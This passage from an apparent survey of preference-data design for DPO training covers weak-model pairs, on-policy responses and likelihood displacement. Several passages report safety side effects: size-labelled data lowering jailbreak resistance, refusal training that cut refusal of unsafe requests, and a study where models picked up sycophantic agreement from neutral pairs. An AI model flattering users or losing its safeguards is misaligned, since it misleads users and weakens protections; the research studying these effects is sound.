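Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, as expected. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81.1, even though no response in the training data had more than three. The model extrapolated, learning to write more headings from examples that all had fewer than it wrote before training.

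The model also overshot, turning nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss falls whenever the model widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and a general preference for headings does this on every pair at once. The loss has no target of three headings. Pairs in which a response lost for having too many headings would have counteracted this preference, but the dataset had none.

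Extrapolation is therefore desirable for traits like correctness, where more is always better, but risky for traits like length or formatting, where there can be too much. Real pairs differ in both kinds of trait. Like DPO, SFT can overshoot. Training on responses with nine headings led to an average of 24.6 headings, though a few runaway outputs can pull up an average like this.

### Model size as a substitute for annotation

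Geng and colleagues adapted the Tülu 3 recipe to choose the preferred response by model size instead of GPT-4o's scores, and to generate responses with small models instead of large ones. For 264,806 of Tülu 3's instructions, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct wrote the rejected one. This saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o fees and cut the computation for generating the data to roughly 6% of the original.

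The trained model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the model trained on Tülu 3's preference data and 57.2 for the starting model. GPT-4o rated the 3B model's responses at 3.98 out of 5 and Tülu 3's chosen responses at 4.44, so the cheaper data worked as well even though its chosen responses were clearly worse.

But "weak" needs some care here. The table compares the starting model with two of the models that wrote chosen responses, and with the results of training on their pairs:

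| Benchmark | Starting model | Qwen 3B itself | After 3B over 1.5B | Qwen 1.5B itself | After 1.5B over 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 | 44.2 | 72.5 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 7.2 | 15.8 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 | 41.6 | 39.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 45.8 | 59.3 |

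The 3B model was about as strong as the starting model on average, and stronger on 7 of the 11 benchmarks. About two-thirds of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, MATH (competition maths problems) and TruthfulQA. The 3B model was ahead on all three, so some of that gain may come from ordinary learning from a better model. IFEval is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because the score rose by 7.3 points even though the 3B model was worse than the starting model on that benchmark.

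The 1.5B model is a stricter test because it averaged 11.4 points less than the starting model. Training with its responses as chosen and a 0.5B model's as rejected still raised the starting model's average by 2.1 points. On GSM8K the gain was 3.8 points, although the 1.5B model scored almost 10 points lower than the starting model. A third pair, with Llama 3.2 3B's responses chosen over Llama 3.2 1B's, brought the average to 61.1.

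GPT-4o agreed with the labels based on size on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower average (62.9) than training on the size labels. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked size labels against known answers. In most pairs, both responses were right or both were wrong. Where only one was right, the larger model had written it in 84.5% to 89.1% of cases for questions that required searching, but only about 66% for maths problems. Size is therefore a poor guide to a single maths pair, and training on size labels can work only because the errors partly cancel over thousands of pairs.

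The heuristic also assumes that the larger model is better at everything the developer cares about. On tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), Qwen 3B scored 57.6 and Qwen 1.5B 71.1, so the labels favoured the less resistant model. Training on this pair lowered the starting model's score from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on Tülu 3's data. Geng and colleagues suggest that favouring the less resistant model caused the extra drop. That can't explain the whole drop, because training on the Llama pair, in which the larger model was more resistant, still lowered the score to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the instructions, which all these datasets share, don't bring out useful differences in safety.

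### Why the difference between two weak models can help

Geng and colleagues also proved that this kind of learning works in logistic regression, a much simpler setting. Each model is a vector $\theta$, and each input $x$ is a random vector of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. A model labels an input 1 if the inner product $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. A perfect model $\theta^*$ supplies the true labels. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. At 36° it is right 80% of the time, and at 90° it is right half the time.

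Two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, label every input. Training raises the probability that the student gives $\theta_c$'s label and lowers the probability that it gives $\theta_r$'s. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, each update moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

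Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever $\theta_c$ is the more accurate teacher, however bad both are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. The student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

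where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ at right angles to $\theta^*$. The right side is large only when the teachers' errors, after subtraction, point the same way as the student's own errors. In high dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so this rarely happens. The last step of the proof shows that training on random batches stays close to the average path if the batches are large enough and the learning rate is small enough.

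Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of random pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy help a student with 80% accuracy when $d$ is above 2,000.

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. In this example, if the three models' errors are all at right angles to each other, the accuracy of a student of length 1 peaks at 80.2% as training moves it along $v$. If training continues, the student ends up pointing along $v$ and its accuracy falls towards 57%, below both teachers. The same overshoot occurred in the heading experiment.

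The result is much better if the two teachers make errors in the same direction, because most of the errors then cancel in the subtraction. Accuracy in the example could then reach 87.4%. Two models from the same family probably share many mistakes, so pairing them may help cancel errors, in addition to making their sizes comparable.

The theorem's setting differs substantially from language model training. Its main conclusion assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, whereas language models learn from overlapping text, and the teachers may share errors with each other and with the student. The theorem also uses a simpler loss than DPO, without the logistic function or the reference model. It shows why two bad sets of labels can still contain a useful signal, but it can't be used to predict how much a given pair will help.

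### Does the quality of the chosen response still matter?

Pan and colleagues found that the chosen response's quality mattered most and that the rejected response had a limited effect. Geng and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite from 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the gap in quality by having GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained model's average rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's dataset fitted the same curve, although its developers had built it quite differently.

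They then took the best dataset for each chosen model. As the chosen model got stronger, results improved quickly until it was about as strong as the starting model, and little after that. Taking the best dataset favours large chosen models, since the 72B model had six possible partners and the 1.5B model only one, so this selection probably didn't hide a benefit from better chosen responses. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from models stronger than the starting model, and even SFT on the 72B model's responses improved results less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model. The starting model had already been through SFT on strong data, which may have left less to gain from further SFT.

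Geng and colleagues reconcile the two factors with a threshold. The chosen response must not be much worse than what the starting model writes, and above that level the size of the gap matters most. There is little evidence for where the threshold lies, because only one dataset, 1.5B over 0.5B, had chosen responses from a much weaker model. Training on it still helped, but less than its gap predicted.

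Both teams trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement. The choice of benchmarks explains some of it. Pan and colleagues found that chosen quality had large effects on AlpacaEval 2 and small ones on GSM8K. AlpacaEval 2 is only one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average. Across their three small-model datasets, scores range from 15.8 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, but only from 79.8 to 83.4 on GSM8K. The rejected responses also changed, so chosen quality may not account for the whole range, but AlpacaEval 2 is much more sensitive to the choice of pair.

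The two teams also varied quality in different ways. Pan and colleagues ranked several responses to the same instruction, so their top tier contained the best response to each one. Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote all the chosen responses. A stronger model's responses may be only slightly better on average, and some will still be poor. The two scoring scales can't be compared directly, but picking the best response to each instruction probably raises quality more consistently than switching models does.

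The results conflict less than the conclusions. Pan and colleagues' worst combination, a low-scoring response preferred over the lowest-scoring one, still doubled the starting model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Geng and colleagues got their worst results from some of their best chosen responses. Training the model to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse than it was before training. The likelihood of both responses fell during training, and they suspect that the model was learning to avoid answers better than its own.

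Most plausibly, a good chosen response can't make up for too small a gap in quality between it and the rejected one. Once the gap is wide enough, better chosen responses still raise a judge model's scores for conversation, but they help much less on questions with a checkable answer. Training on Pan and colleagues' tiers and evaluating on all 11 of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks would test this with fairly little compute.

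### Preference data in Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

Two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, were also trained on response pairs labeled by model size. SmolLM3 came out in July 2025, the same month as Geng and colleagues' paper, so its developers probably arrived at the method separately. Both teams paired responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B, which gave a wide quality gap without a judge. Their chosen responses weren't weak, however, because Qwen3-32B is much stronger than SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, or the 7B version of Olmo 3.

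Olmo 3's developers first updated the previous version's preference data with better response models, but this brought no improvement. According to the slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, they fixed this by putting weak models back into the pool that the judge scored, using the worst response as the rejected one, and adding pairs labelled by model size. *Olmo 3* reports that the new judged pairs clearly outperformed the old data. Judged pairs and size-labelled pairs improved different benchmarks, so the developers combined them. The best number of pairs varied by task.

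Size labels didn't avoid the usual bias towards length. In a fifth of the size-labelled pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, compared with 538 tokens in the judged pairs. The pairs may have subtler side effects too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn a habit of agreeing with users from pairs with neutral content, in experiments that include Olmo 3's Qwen pair.

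Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a model that can answer with or without writing out its reasoning. The developers used Tülu 3's preference data for direct answers and the Qwen3 pairs for reasoning. They trained with anchored preference optimisation, a variant of DPO that they found more stable. Scores improved in maths, science, coding and chat. This is evidence that the method is practical, but Hugging Face doesn't compare the Qwen3 pairs with any alternative, so it doesn't show that the method works better than using a judge.

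### Replications and failures in 2026

The basic result also holds for reasoning models. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on solutions to 16,500 maths problems. SFT on solutions from s1-7B, a weaker reasoning model, made it worse. DPO improved it when the same solutions were the preferred responses and solutions from s1-3B were the rejected ones. The improvement was about as large as with DPO on solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 that a program had checked for correct answers. Replacing s1-7B with stronger models barely changed the maths results but steadily improved those in science and coding.

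A second experiment by Lee, Zhou and colleagues fits the hypothesis less well. They paired one model's solutions to 3,500 problems, making a dataset for each combination of correct and incorrect answers. All four datasets raised the maths average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, including the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones. The team infers that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. That could be right, but some of the gain might also come from any DPO training on maths solutions, regardless of which solution is labelled as preferred. A run with random labels would help to separate these explanations.

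Sun and colleagues trained two models on responses from each of seven pairs of weak models, and every pair raised both models' average scores. Qwen3-8B's average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the pair. An eighth pair, two search models called ZeroSearch, lowered the score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. They suggest that the two ZeroSearch models differed in unhelpful ways because they had trained on tasks of different difficulty. The drop could also be chance, because MuSiQue scores varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points between training seeds in another of their experiments.

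The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They kept the instructions from Olmo 2's preference data but replaced the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. The original data, which used many response models and a judge, improved the 1B Olmo 2 SFT model by 4.80 points on average over four benchmarks. Pairs from just two models lowered its score by 0.14 points on average. Six other starting models also did worse with the two-model pairs than with the original data.

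Their explanation is that two fixed models differ consistently in style. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bold text. If the larger model uses it in a share $p_c$ of responses and the smaller in a share $p_r$, someone who saw only that feature could pick the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

Suppose the preferred response always comes from the same model, which uses bold text in 90% of its responses, while the other model uses it in 30%. Choosing the response with bold text, and guessing when both or neither have it, then picks the preferred response 80% of the time, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce that. With many response models, the one that uses more bold text sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so bold text is a weaker predictor of which response is preferred. A judge that favors bold text would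 bring some of the bias back.

The data fits this account. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. Length was balanced between the Olmo 2 models, but a simple classifier given only formatting could still tell their maths answers apart fairly well (an AUROC of 0.83), and it did so perfectly for another pair of models. During training, models also learned to rank the single-pair data much more accurately without improving on the benchmarks, as one would expect if they were learning style.

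The comparison with the original data changes both the responses and the annotator, so Curci and colleagues also tried nine response models, ranking them by benchmark score instead of using a judge. The average gain was higher than with single pairs for Qwen2-1.5B (1.45 points, up from 0.55) and Gemma2-2B (2.00, up from 0.82). It rose slightly for a third model and fell slightly for a fourth. Variety seems to help, but it produces only part of the gain from the judged data.

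These results conflict with an experiment by Geng and colleagues on the 7B version of the Olmo 2 SFT model. Training it on pairs in which Qwen2.5 3B's response was chosen over Qwen2.5 1.5B's raised its average benchmark score from 50.0 to 55.0, matching the 54.8 reached with Olmo 2's own preference data. On versions of the same four benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used, the gain was about 6 points. The larger starting model may have been less susceptible to misleading differences in style. The Qwen2.5 response pairs may also have offered less of a shortcut, since the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777). Until someone trains both starting models on both sets of pairs, a developer who wants to skip the judge should at least check how well length and formatting alone predict the chosen response.

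## Which models write the responses

Curci and colleagues attributed the poor results of their two-model pairs to the responses' style, which revealed the label. Style is one of two reasons why it can matter which model wrote a response, even when the response's score stays the same.

The other reason is that DPO changes the probabilities of particular responses, so its effect depends on how likely the model was to write them. Making one of the model's common mistakes less likely improves the answers users get. If only a much weaker model would make the mistake, the same training may change little. On-policy responses are ones the model is likely to write, but several may be too alike to teach it much.

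### Mixing the model's own responses with others

He and colleagues compared four ways of mixing authors, drawing the pairs for each instruction from one of these sets:

- the other models' responses only
- all the pairs among five responses, one from the starting model and four from other models
- one response from the starting model, paired with each of four from other models
- the starting model's responses only

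Each method supplied four pairs per instruction with the same distribution of margins. Pairing one on-policy response with one off-policy response worked best, beating purely off-policy pairs by an average of 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56. Mixed pairs also did best when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the annotator, so these fairly small gaps are less likely to be due to chance.

In the winning arrangement, the starting model's response can be either the chosen or the rejected one. If it scores 7 and the others score 9, 8, 6 and 4, it is rejected in two pairs and chosen in two. Across the dataset, the starting model's responses averaged 6.69, and the averages of the 16 other models had a mean of 6.45, so it was probably chosen about as often as it was rejected. If so, knowing which model wrote a response would be little help in predicting its label.

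Pan and colleagues used a much smaller share of on-policy data. They picked 10% or 20% of the instructions in an off-policy dataset, sampled eight responses to each from the starting model, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In their algorithm, if this response scores higher than the dataset's chosen response, it becomes the new chosen response and the old one becomes the rejected response. Otherwise, the sampled response becomes the rejected one.

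| Chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| High quality | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 63.2 |
| High quality | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 76.2 | 56.4 | 63.4 |
| Lower quality | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 61.4 |
| Lower quality | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 76.3 | 56.2 | 61.3 |
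| Lower quality | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 61.5 |

With high-quality chosen responses, changing 10% of the pairs added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. However, TruthfulQA fell by 1.9 points, and the mean of all five benchmarks rose by only 0.8. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

The gain with lower-quality responses was at most 1.9 points and may have been only 1.0, because it is unclear which baseline applies. The baseline of 25.8 matches the model that Pan and colleagues trained on their "low" tier of chosen responses, but the mean score they give for the chosen responses is that of the "medium" tier, whose model scored 26.7. In either case, on-policy data seems to add to good chosen responses rather than make up for poor ones.

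Authorship may not have caused the gains, because the procedure also replaces a rejected response with a better one and sometimes improves the chosen one. Pan and colleagues' main text describes the new responses as rejected ones, but the algorithm allows them to be either chosen or rejected, so it's unclear how often the model's own response was chosen.

### When the author gives away the label

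He and colleagues then tied the author to the label. In one dataset, every chosen response was a high-scoring one from the starting model and every rejected response was a low-scoring one from another model. The second dataset reversed the roles. Half of the responses were on-policy in both, as in the best mixture. He and colleagues report three benchmarks for this experiment:

| Training data | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
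|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | 12.50 | 24.3 | 16.87 |
| Own response on either side | 34.7 | 27.98 | 25.5 | 29.39 |
| Own response always chosen | 27.6 | 22.01 | 20.5 | 23.37 |
| Own response always rejected | 15.9 | 12.43 | 19.3 | 15.88 |

When the model's own response was always the preferred one, training still improved scores on the two chat benchmarks substantially but lowered the LiveBench score by 3.8 points. When its response was always the rejected one, training barely improved the chat scores and lowered the LiveBench score by 5 points, leaving the model slightly worse than before.

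He and colleagues suspect that the model learned a shortcut. All the on-policy responses come from one model and probably share a style, so recognising that style is enough to predict the label. Length could be part of the shortcut, since the starting model's responses averaged 318 tokens and the other models' averaged 428. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the difference between the last two rows, because in both, knowing which model wrote a response is enough to predict its label perfectly.

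Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimum of the DPO loss suggests why rejecting the model's own responses does more harm. Suppose that the starting model writes all the rejected responses, so that $\pi_l = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and that other models with the combined distribution $q$ write the chosen ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{q}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{10} = \frac{q^{10}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{9}}$$

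Suppose the other models write response X 30% of the time and response Y 1% of the time, while the starting model writes them 20% and 0.1% of the time. The optimum makes Y about 870,000 times as likely as X, even though the other models write X far more often, because the starting model so rarely writes Y. Real training stops far short of this, but it also moves the model away from text that it writes fluently. With the roles reversed, the optimum favours responses that the starting model writes more often than the others do, and many of those will be familiar text.

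This explanation doesn't account for the selection by score, so it is only a rough guide. It does predict trouble for the common and intuitive recipe of using a stronger model's responses as chosen and the trained model's own as rejected.

### Drawing rejected responses from the current model

Pan and colleagues kept the best response to each instruction as the chosen one and drew the rejected one from the model being trained, sampling again as training progressed. Training on UltraFeedback instructions this way raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 37.6, while SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, their method scored 19.0 and SFT scored 18.7.

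The two methods came within a point of each other on every other benchmark too, as a theorem in the same paper predicts. The proof starts from the DPO gradient, in which the weight of each pair is $\sigma(z)$ with $z = \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)$. Near zero, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. Keeping only the $\tfrac12$ leaves two terms, one that raises the likelihood of the chosen response and one that lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. But the current model wrote the rejected responses, and averaged over its own output, that second term vanishes:

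$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The term in $z$ contributes a small correction to the first part and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Overall,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

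The first term in the large brackets is the SFT loss. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference.

The approximation needs a small $\beta$ because the implicit rewards are $\beta$ times the log-ratios. At $\beta = 0.1$, a log-ratio gap of 3 makes $z = -0.3$, and the approximate weight of 0.425 is almost exact. A gap of 30 makes $z = -3$, where the true weight is 0.047 but the approximation gives −0.25. A 300-token response reaches a gap of 30 if the log-probabilities shift by an average of 0.1 per token, so the theorem describes early training better than late training. The experiment suggests that the similarity to SFT lasts longer than the proof guarantees.

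If this kind of online DPO is close to SFT, the rejected responses add little. Ordinary DPO with off-policy rejected responses from the "worst" tier scored 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2, 1.1 points lower than the online version. It scored higher than the online version on the other four benchmarks (for example, 77.4 against 74.5 on IFEval).

### Why the two studies disagree

He et al. and Pan et al. each trained the same starting model to prefer other models' good responses to its own. One team made the model slightly worse, while the other nearly tripled its score on AlpacaEval 2.

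Training settings are an unlikely cause. Both teams used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. He and colleagues trained for one pass with a batch size of 16, or about 1,900 updates on 30,000 pairs. Pan and colleagues trained for two passes with a batch size of 32, or about 2,600 updates on UltraFeedback. If longer training made the problem worse, Pan and colleagues should have seen more of it. The benchmarks differ, but Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 both use a judge model to score chat, so it would be odd for scores on one to triple while scores on the other hardly changed.

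Wide score margins could explain part of the performance drops in *AIR*. *AIR* paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones and doesn't report matching the margins to those of the mixed dataset. In its margin experiment, wide margins lowered Arena-Hard scores by 11.8 points compared with moderate ones. The margin might therefore explain all of the 7.1-point drop from always choosing the model's own response, but probably not all of the 18.8-point drop from always rejecting it.

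The most convincing difference is that Pan and colleagues resampled the rejected responses from the model as it trained, whereas those in *AIR* stayed fixed. With resampling, training stops lowering the probability of a kind of response once the model stops writing it. When the model's output matches the chosen responses, the updates toward chosen responses and away from rejected ones cancel on average. With fixed responses, the cancellation in Pan and colleagues' proof holds only for the first update. After that, DPO keeps lowering the probability of responses the model may no longer write, which makes other responses more likely.

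In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues sampled one response from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 32,000 UltraFeedback instructions. They used it as the rejected response and a new response by GPT-4 Turbo as the chosen one. They measured the results on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. DPO on these fixed pairs lowered the score by at least 5.0 points at all 18 checkpoints, the first taken after a single pass through the data. SFT on the same GPT-4 Turbo responses raised it by up to 2.5 points. The chosen responses were therefore useful, and the harm came from adding the model's own fixed responses as rejected ones.

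Fixed rejected responses don't always do this much damage. In Geng and colleagues' label-reversal experiment, an 8B model that learned to prefer a 3B model's responses to its own lost only 0.7 points. Both are Llama models, so they probably write alike and gave DPO less of a stylistic difference to exaggerate. In *AIR*, by contrast, the off-policy responses came from many model families.

A preference dataset can work even when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues did this in their work on delta learning, pairing a 3B Qwen model with a 1.5B one. The shared family may help here too, but it could matter more that neither model is the one being trained, so DPO doesn't systematically suppress the trained model's own responses. Curci and colleagues' failures show that a shared family isn't enough to prevent the model from learning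 a shortcut.

Researchers could settle most of this by training three models on the instructions and chosen responses from the worst dataset in *AIR*, keeping the average margin the same. The first would use rejected responses sampled once before training, and the second would use rejected responses resampled every few hundred updates. In the third, the model's own fixed response would be preferred in half the pairs and rejected in the other half. If only the first model did badly, the cause would be fixed rejected responses that all come from the starting model. If the first two did equally badly, the shortcut would be the better explanation. If all three did, the better explanation would be the margin. Running SFT on the chosen responses would also show whether they were good enough to learn from.

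### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, which occurs when training lowers the loss but also makes the chosen responses less likely. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

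They showed it in an extremely simple setting. Models read a statement and answered with one token whether they agreed. After SFT on the preferred answers, the researchers trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. These are averages over ten runs:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen answer | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
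| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", and "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", and "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Training OLMo to say "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". Probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning only when the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings.

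This happens because of how a language model picks a token. It turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and multiplies this by a stored vector for each token. The larger the product, the likelier the token. Suppose each vector is a single number, and the stored numbers are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training has to increase the text's number, because "No" has the higher stored number. If the text's number rises by 1, the product rises by 1 for "Yes", but falls by 1 for "No" and by 1.5 for "Never".

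Suppose the probabilities start at 10% for "Yes", 70% for "No" and 20% for "Never", and a training step changes them to 47%, 45% and 8%. "No" is now nearly six times as likely as "Never", up from 3.5 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But "Yes" has become the most likely answer. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and the step that separates them also makes the model less likely to express that meaning.

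For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes as it goes through response $y$. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H(y_w), H(y_l)\rangle - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A higher score means more similar responses and a greater risk of displacement. In UltraFeedback and another dataset, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to it, while other measures based on embeddings or shared tokens did not. The theory behind the score treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, which isn't true of a real model, so this test on real data matters more than the proof.

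When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. If a developer samples both responses from a model that already refuses most unsafe requests, many pairs will contain two refusals. DPO then trains the model to prefer one refusal to the other, and may make what they have in common less likely. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

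Later work has tried to fix this by changing the loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that a model can reach an arbitrarily low DPO loss by making the rejected response unlikely enough, even if the chosen response also becomes less likely. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. A model that changes these to 0.8 and 0.05 has done what the developer wanted, and its loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.63. A model that changes them to 0.1 and 0.0001 has a lower loss, 0.45, although it now gives about 90% of its probability to other responses.

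An SFT term on the chosen response counteracts this, but its strength is hard to set. At a common setting ($\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the SFT term), it pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. Cho and colleagues instead replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, which can't fall to zero. They prove that, with a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability of the chosen response in the example couldn't fall below 0.2. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to real datasets, which have thousands of pairs that affect each other.

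Displacement might also explain why purely on-policy pairs performed worse than mixed ones in *AIR*, since two responses from one model tend to be more alike. *AIR* doesn't report the likelihoods needed to test this.

### Pairs made by revising one response

Similar responses also have an advantage, because if two responses differ in only one respect, the model can't learn from irrelevant differences between them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built pairs of similar responses with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model being trained answers an instruction, and a stronger model makes small changes to improve the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In one example, the original answer gave the wrong number of restaurants in Paris, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number while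 keeping the outline.

They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs for the same instructions. The table shows how many tokens the two responses share, as a percentage of all the distinct tokens in either, and the change in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MixEval-Hard score at the best of 18 checkpoints:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Shared tokens | DPO | SFT on chosen | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
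| GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Model's own | 43% | +0.55 | +0.95 | +7.65 |
| Model's own, preferred by judge | Model's own | 39% | +4.00 | +0.65 | +4.65 |
| Other model's, preferred by judge | Other model's | 18% | +1.10 | −1.95 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new response | Model's own | 24% | −5.00 | +2.45 | −1.70 |

In both the first and last rows, GPT-4 Turbo produces the final version of every chosen response and the trained model writes every rejected one. Revising instead of rewriting improved the DPO result by 5.6 points. The pairs in the third row share the fewest tokens, yet DPO still helped a little. Large differences between responses seem to do the most harm when they correlate with whether a response is chosen or rejected.

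With DPO, though, the revised pairs did worse than pairs of the model's own responses. The headline gain of 7.65 points depends on a different loss from the same paper, a form of anchored preference optimisation (the family of methods that SmolLM3's developers used) called APO-zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

DPO only widens the gap between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, while APO-zero separately raises the chosen response's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. APO-zero suits chosen responses that are better than what the model writes. For chosen responses that are worse, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose APO-down, which lowers both likelihoods. APO-down did best on the pairs from other models (+2.70), where models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of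 the chosen responses.

Likelihood displacement would explain why revised pairs need a loss like this. These pairs are the most similar in the comparison, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO first raised and then lowered the likelihoods of both responses. But they saw this with all four datasets, and shared tokens are a poor substitute for the CHES score, so the explanation is a guess.

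The size of CLAIR's advantage is also uncertain. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints on the same benchmark used to report the result inflates every method's score, especially for methods with erratic training. On a later edition of MixEval-Hard with different questions, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 5.95 points and the model's own pairs gained 5.35. On AlpacaEval 2, the model's own pairs did better. Revision looks like a good way to use a stronger model's knowledge without teaching its style. But pairs of the model's own responses came close, and they required a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, only to judge the responses.

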